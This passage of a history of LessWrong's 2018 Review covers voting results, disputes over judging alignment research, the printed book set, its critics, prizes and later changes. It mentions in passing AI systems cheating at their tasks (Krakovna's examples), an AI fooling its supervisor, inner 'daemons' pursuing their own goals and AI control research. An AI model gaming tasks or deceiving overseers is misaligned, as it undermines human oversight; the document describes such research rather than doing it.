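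### What Alignment Forum users preferred

After the results came out, someone asked whether alignment researchers would have chosen the same AI posts, and the team published the scores from Alignment Forum users alone. These users' top four matched the full vote exactly, but AI posts filled eight of their top ten places, compared with four in the full vote.

The biggest surprise was "Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?", which rose from 38th to tenth. In it, Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a given problem could contain a "daemon", a part that pursues a goal of its own. Forum users supplied 38 of its 48 points, and 31 of the 36 points for his "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", which rose from 46th to 13th. In that post he proposes calling an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it makes mistakes. The untrollable mathematician post fell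 among the AI posts. Forum users ranked it 12th of them, and other voters supplied more than two-thirds of its points.

These differences would make sense if specialists favored questions they can work on and other readers favored good explanations. But the forum scores come from only some of the 59 voters, so they are even noisier than the full results.

### Who should judge alignment research?

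Arnold thought alignment had made very concrete progress in 2018. From the outside, the field seemed to have gone from no common language to several schools of thought, each with a clear introduction. Some users felt that the alignment posts didn't quite count towards LessWrong's success, because they were hard to follow and appeared on a partly separate site. Arnold sympathised, but thought the alignment work alone was enough to justify the relaunch of LessWrong.

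In *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, Larks wrote that the quality of MIRI's work on the theory of agents is hard for outsiders to judge, because the work requires "considerable belief in their long-term vision" and rarely has local uses. In his retrospective, Arnold suggested holding a separate Alignment Review the following year, perhaps one that covered work published elsewhere.

Shah didn't want the forum to rate outside work. He divided the field into the "MIRI-rationalist" view and everyone else, a split he admitted was uncharitable, and said that the forum mostly saw the MIRI-rationalist view. CHAI had about ten graduate students plus other staff, but only he and Filan could reasonably count as part of the forum. OpenAI's safety team probably had more than ten people, but only Christiano took part, and Ngo was the only participant from DeepMind. Shah expected each side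 to find little use in the other's work, so one side's ratings of the other would be a poor measure of quality. The ratings could still do harm, because no public evaluation of these groups' safety research existed, and newcomers might treat the first one as authoritative and use it to decide where to work.

One user found this very strange. They argued that if people with MIRI's outlook found something valuable in a DeepMind paper, it would surely be good for them to tell each other, and that anyone who picked up a wrong idea could hear the counterarguments and change their mind. The user asked whether Shah, if he doubted that, must also doubt AI debate, a safety proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

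Shah had no objection to a list of useful outside papers, though he doubted it would contain many. He worried about rankings and reviews. He had counterarguments, but they took a long time to explain, and people tend to keep whichever worldview they encounter first. He thought a newcomer who sees 50 experts on one side and one on the other should usually side with the 50, even if the lone expert's arguments seem better. He admitted this was a problem for AI debate too.

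Arnold answered that scientists are always subject to standards they didn't choose, since journals and conferences reject papers for their own reasons. He compared the idea to GiveWell, which ranks charities by its own criteria whether or not the charities share them. But he accepted the point about representation, and preferred a review hosted on the forum with real participation from the other groups. He thought a short survey might attract researchers who dislike arguing online. He also wanted to avoid a ranked list, because the stakes were higher than for the site's other posts and he expected prestige to distort the results more.

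Somebody had proposed giving each organisation a fixed share of the votes. Shah thought this would mostly give him and Ngo a lot of power, and they were both closer to MIRI's view than their colleagues were. He expected those colleagues to decide the review wasn't worth their time.

The forum users' votes only partly support Shah's complaint. Forum users put two defences of MIRI's approach at the top, but so did the full electorate. They also ranked Shah's own post fifth, up from 13th in the full vote, and ranked two of Christiano's posts higher than the full electorate did. Neither Shah nor Christiano worked at MIRI. This is some evidence that the forum's regulars had varied views, but it can't show what the researchers who stayed away would have chosen.

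The idea returned in the review of posts from 2021, when users could nominate work from outside LessWrong, but the organisers did little to promote the option. They also said that many people in the field, including Shah, wanted more of a review process. Shah replied that his view was mixed. He thought too much alignment writing was confused or asserted things without arguing for them, but reviewers would need better judgement than the authors to fix that, and he didn't expect them to have it. He predicted that they would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing instead of checking the details, which would be more useful. Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, agreed with him.

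An organiser found this self-defeating, since both men presumably thought they could write a good review themselves. Shah replied that he had posted several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months, and regularly sent researchers private feedback on their papers. He said making that feedback public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for strangers and meet a higher standard. Another commenter suggested that researchers spend six months solely on resolving their deepest disagreements. Shah guessed that he had already spent about that long on them in total, and said the hard part was finding an approach that would make progress.

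## The book set, the prizes and the changes to later reviews

While the vote was under way, the team planned a single book of 25 to 30 posts, about 100,000 words. On December 1, 2020, ten months after the results, Pace announced a set of five volumes, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*. He made the set with Jacob Lagerros of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the rest of the LessWrong team. The volumes are called Epistemology, Agency, Coordination, Curiosity and Alignment. Each measures four inches by six because test readers read that size most. The set cost $29, including shipping.

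Pace announced 41 top-voted essays. According to the preface, which the computer scientist William Gasarch (2022) quotes in *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*, there are 44 posts. The table of contents also has 44 entries, and Pace mentioned "a few extra essays to give context", so the set probably contains 41 essays from the vote plus three extras. Gasarch counted 45, apparently because he counted two essays by Katja Grace about the slow pace of early invention separately.

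### What the editors kept and changed

The set included all 16 posts in the top 15 places. Below that, the editors used their discretion. They left out Scott Alexander's "A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy", about why so few of the site's readers got rich from Bitcoin, although it was among the 15 highest-ranked posts not about AI. They also left out Grace's "Will AI See Sudden Progress?" (64 points) and Larks's survey of alignment research (57 points), but included Christiano's question about minimal circuits (48 points).

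The team later said it had left out a couple of posts because of their length and added brief notes about a few lower-ranked posts it considered important. Length is probably why it left out Larks's survey, which is very long, but is a less likely reason for leaving out Alexander's essay, which is fairly short.

Some essays were edited or retitled for print. Pace heavily edited his own "A Sketch of Good Communication". Every title in Curiosity is a question, so "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated" became "Is There an Untrollable Mathematician?"

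The set collected posts from 2018 but was printed two years later, and several readers were bothered that the title left out the year. One wrote that anybody who saw a LessWrong volume called "Alignment" would expect the best the site had ever published on the subject, not just the best of one year. The makers had originally called the set "The LessWrong Review 2018", but people they tried this title on thought the book had come out in 2018 or that the essays must be out of date.

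### Was a book worth making?

When the results came out, a commenter on *2018 Review* asked why there should be a book. The commenter noted that each post had only 10 to 20 voters, hoped each voter was buying at least 50 copies, and suspected that the team mainly wanted to say it had published a book. Another user replied that a tiny print run could make sense as a souvenir for the community, since short runs are cheap. The critic answered that printing was hardly the main cost. The organisers referred to their original reasons. One was that authors have more incentive to clean up an essay before it is printed, because they can't easily correct it afterwards.

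Someone later reported in the same thread, with some surprise, that the set had sold 1,000 copies. That is about 17 copies for each of the 59 voters, so the critic had underestimated demand. But the critic had also written that a book made little sense even at 1,000 copies, and the finances are consistent with that. According to a commenter's summary of an answer on Reddit, the team had paid for one print run at a loss. A profit was unlikely, but any would go to the nonprofit behind the site.

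The essays were also free online. Gasarch, who has published a book based on his own blog, said such books are still worth buying because good entries are hard to find in a large archive and people want to read a book in a way they don't want to read a screen. One LessWrong reader agreed, saying that whenever they read the site in a browser, it turned into procrastination.

### What reviewers made of the books

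Gasarch, who works at the University of Maryland, had heard of LessWrong but never read it, so he was a good test of Pace's claim that newcomers could read the set largely on its own. He was not entirely independent, since Habryka had offered him the review and Pace proofread it. He recommended the set and rated every essay excellent, good or "meh".

| Volume | Excellent | Good | Meh |
|---|---|---|---|
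| Epistemology | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Agency | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Coordination | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Curiosity | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Alignment | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Coordination was his favourite. In Alignment, he praised Krakovna's examples of AI systems cheating at their tasks, which he thought made the problem clear, and Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue. He thought the volume then got bogged down in a series of essays on iterated amplification, which took up about a third of the book. This is Christiano's proposal for building powerful AI in small steps. Developers start with a system they can trust, perhaps a human, and make it smarter by letting it think for longer or work with copies of itself. They then train a new system under the amplified system's supervision and repeat the process. The new system should be smarter than the original but not smart enough to fool its supervisor.

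As he read the book, Gasarch kept shouting at it to just try the ideas out. After he posted a draft of his review on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo explained that nobody could yet, because AI was not capable enough. He compared researchers to someone in medieval Europe who owns a dragon egg and has to work out how to tame the dragon before it hatches. Gasarch added the explanation to his review but was only partly persuaded. He thought debating an idea that nobody can test is worthwhile if it produces interesting results, and he hadn't seen any here.

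Gasarch's draft also misdescribed the proposal as a requirement that an AI explain its actions at regular intervals, and Kokotajlo corrected him. Gasarch, a computer science professor, had read a third of a book about iterated amplification without picking up its central idea. This is stronger evidence against the volume as an introduction than his marks are.

The other volumes had a milder form of the same problem. Gasarch wanted more examples, and he compiled a glossary of 30 terms he had to look up or ask about. One was "Hansonian death trap", from an essay on prediction markets. He emailed the economist Robin Hanson to ask what it meant, and Hanson replied that he had never heard the phrase.

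Jacob Falkovich, a blogger who also posts on LessWrong, reviewed only the Epistemology volume. He was much closer to the project, since Pace had sent him a free copy and he asked his readers to review one of his own posts for the next year's contest. Even so, while he thought all the essays were worth reading, he was not sure they made sense as a book, because a public vote on one year's posts isn't designed to produce a coherent collection. He would have preferred Pace to choose essays that made sense to him.

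Falkovich's preferences also differed from the voters'. He called the third-placed essay, "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization", the underwhelming one of the bunch. He was most impressed by Sarah Constantin's "Naming the Nameless", an essay outside the top 15 about how style and taste carry information about a culture. Demski's sixth-placed essay on explanation was too technical for him, so he followed the book's suggestion and read Demski's illustrated post instead. Gasarch had wanted to ask whether the method in the sixth-placed essay worked and whether anyone could test it.

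Arnold had already noted a conflict in his February 2020 retrospective, before the book existed, between posts worth showing to the rest of the world and posts that deserved a reward even though they were very technical or belonged to a long-running conversation.

### Arnold's verdict

Arnold concluded in that retrospective, with caveats, that the Review had been worth it and that the team should do it again. He had enjoyed the several hours he spent rereading and comparing posts, which gave him a clearer sense of how the site's ideas fitted together. But work that he had expected to take a couple of weeks took him a month and a half.

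Arnold thought the Review had done a decent job of finding the best posts. The post with the most karma in 2018, "Arbital Postmortem", did not feature in it. He gave much of the credit to a simple filter that required somebody to have used a post and be willing to endorse it. If he was right, a good part of the sorting happened during nominations, the stage that took the least effort for everyone involved.

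His other evidence was weaker. He pointed to the handful of revised posts he knew of and to a healthier range of authors on the site. From 2017 he could recall Yudkowsky and perhaps five others whose posts had excited him, whereas the Review of 2018 featured about 40 authors. This comparison exaggerates the change because it sets the authors one reader liked against everybody on the ballot. Arnold partly allowed for this by adding that the top half of the ballot alone would still be an improvement.

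Arnold expected most of the benefit to come from better long-term incentives, which he also found hardest to judge. He bet that if LessWrong kept reviewing its old posts, it would have demonstrably better standards of reasoning in a decade. He didn't have a strong sense that the Review had settled any debates, and he couldn't tell whether other participants had come to feel, as he did, that they partly owned the site's intellectual work.

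Bloom was more cautious. He thought Pace's report of the results implied more confidence in a yearly Review than he had. To him it was "not obvious that it was worth it, but still quite possible". He wanted the team to assess the project straight away and again about a year later, before starting another. Like Arnold, he expected many of the benefits to build up slowly and be hard to measure. That is reasonable, but it means the team could run ten Reviews before anyone could check whether Arnold had won his bet.

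Arnold saw problems in the brief nominations, the shortage of reviewers and the influence of prestige. He also thought that 75 posts were more than people could easily think about at once. He considered giving each user ten random posts to judge, adding a button for seconding a nomination, and replacing the single score with a survey. The survey would ask separately whether a post was important, whether its reasoning was sound and whether it belonged in a public book. He suspected that people would find the questions repetitive, but he wanted to try the survey at least once.

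One reader objected to the goal of getting authors to improve their old posts, because a rewrite can be less clear than the original and makes earlier comments harder to follow. Arnold replied that the team had a partly finished feature that let readers switch to a post's earlier versions and used an icon to mark comments written before a major revision. This largely satisfied the reader.

### Paying authors and reviewers

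The team announced the prizes on December 2, 2020, the same day it launched the Review of 2019 posts. In *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, Arnold had promised $2,000 in author prizes for the top three to five posts. Demski and Garrabrant received $200 each for "Embedded Agents". Reviewers received $300, $200 or $100. Kosoy earned $300 for her reviews of "Realism about rationality", Shah's post on coherence arguments and Christiano's "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'". Ngo and Shah got $50 each for their part in the discussion.

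One user thought it was a bit silly to let Yudkowsky compete on a site he had founded, and compared it to Taylor Swift entering a song contest on a Taylor Swift fan site. Someone replied that he hadn't come first, and that the Review was supposed to find the best work, whoever wrote it.

The first Review's prizes arrived more than ten months after the vote, too late to do much for people who said that reviewing felt like work. In later Reviews, the team paid reviewers sooner and paid them more. In the third Review, which covered posts from 2020, they awarded prizes in instalments while people were still writing. The totals in *2020 Review* come to $3,600 for 22 reviewers. A year later, the organisers had already awarded $4,425 by the time they published *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*. They aimed to pay at least $50 to $100 for any review that showed some effort, and invited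 people who were unsure about the payoff to arrange something privately. This was close to the direct payment they had considered during the first Review.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth won the largest author total in *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, $2,800. That was more than the team had offered all authors combined for the first review.

### How the ballot changed

For the Review of 2019 posts, the team let anyone who had registered before 2019 vote, but it mainly used the votes of people with 1,000 karma to choose essays for the next book. Of the 88 voters, 61 had that much karma. The year before, 59 people had voted, all with 1,000 karma, so almost all the growth came from people with less karma.

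The team also added "quick note" buttons, which let voters record specific opinions about a post alongside their score. These were a modest version of the survey Arnold had wanted. Another new button shifted all of a person's votes up or down together, and the organisers advised voters to keep their average between −1 and 1. This dealt with the advantage that the most strategic voters had in the first Review. One person's votes had ranged from about −1 to +8 the first time and now ranged from −3 to +6.

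The free negative vote also came back briefly. The organisers left out the fix when they opened the ballot, and noticed two days later. Only one person had voted early enough to be affected, and they returned to find their finished ballot over budget.

Some voters said they had given many alignment posts a zero because they couldn't judge them, which raised the worry that adding up votes was unfair to technical work. A commenter found that AI posts had received about as many nonzero votes as other posts, and that ranking posts by their average vote would hardly have changed the order.

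In the Review of 2020 posts, the team tried a ballot with seven buttons for each post, three of them negative. The software still deducted points at the quadratic rate but no longer showed voters how many they had used. When Arnold wrote *do you want quadratic voting in the final voting phase*, 175 people had voted, but only 73 of them had voted on five or more posts. He thought the new votes reflected how good people considered each post, while the previous year's had felt more like an arbitrary way of sorting them.

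Few people used the negative buttons, and Arnold would have preferred a single one, worth −4. Each use would take 10 of a voter's points, so nobody could push down every post they didn't care about using only a few points. One reader thought downvotes that took few points could be a good thing, depending on whether the organisers wanted to reward posts that many people mildly liked or posts that divided opinion.

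### The Review by 2026

The most recent completed Review covered posts from 2024 and ended in February 2026. The team published the rules in *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025) and the results in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026). On the usual schedule, the Review of 2025 posts starts in December 2026.

| | Review of 2018 posts | Review of 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written that year | More than 2,000 | 4,826 |
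| Needed to advance | Two written nominations | Two positive preliminary votes |
| Posts nominated | 98 | 671 |
| Posts in the final results | 75 | 196 |
| Reviewers | 39 | 94 |
| Voters | 59 | 363 |
| Weight of each ballot | Equal | Depends on the voter's "Strong Vote" power |
| Main product | Five printed volumes | 50 posts displayed online |

Several of the original faults have been fixed. A quick preliminary vote has replaced the written nominations, which people had kept brief. The software now scales down any ballot that uses more than 500 points, so nobody has to decide whether to throw it out. A post officially needs at least one review to reach the final vote, as was also intended in the first Review, although one user asked why a post with no reviews was eligible.

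Turnout has grown sixfold, but many of the new voters cast few votes. Only 135 of the 363 voters cast six or more. Despite the better prizes, the number of reviewers has grown only in proportion to the number of posts in the final results, with roughly one reviewer for every two posts in both years.

The first Review gave every voter the same 500 points. The new rule weights ballots by Strong Vote power, which is how much a user's strongest everyday vote counts and which rises with karma. This gives more influence to people whose writing has been popular, although Arnold started the Review partly because he distrusted popularity.

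The team has stopped printing books. LessWrong lists printed sets only for 2018, 2019 and 2020. The second, *The Engines of Cognition*, came out in December 2021, and the third, *The Carving of Reality*, in August 2023, a year and a half after the vote behind it. When the first set appeared, one of its makers had warned that he didn't want to commit to a book every year. Winning posts now get a place on a "Best of LessWrong" page, and some have had artwork made for them. To keep people thinking about the Review all year, LessWrong has also experimented with prediction markets where users bet on which posts will do well in it. These markets can only forecast what voters will reward, so they don't address the prestige problem.

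The team still argues every year about whether the Review is a good use of its time. One of the team's more sceptical members, who launched the 2024 round, wrote that they always decide it is, or at least get so tired of arguing that "sheer momentum forces our hands". He thought it was probably worth doing because most questions on LessWrong can't be settled by an experiment. The site therefore needs another way to check whether a post that excited everyone still makes sense a year or two later.

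Some users doubted that the Review could identify popular posts that turned out to be wrong. One proposed an "anti-review" to find the posts that were most loved and most wrong, since the existing process is designed to pick winners and involves little effort to refute posts. The reply was that anyone can compare the posts with the most karma to the Review's results and see which ones dropped. The site also shows well-received criticism next to winning posts. For example, readers who skim the "Best of LessWrong" page see Wentworth's objection beside a leading post about AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users.

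Another user pointed out that the rules discourage criticism of weak posts. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, and even a hostile review counts, so a critic who is the first to review a bad post helps it advance. The user suggested letting reviewers mark a review as critical so that it would not count towards the requirement. Somebody replied that any review also puts the post back on the front page, where people who liked it are more likely to see it and vote for it.
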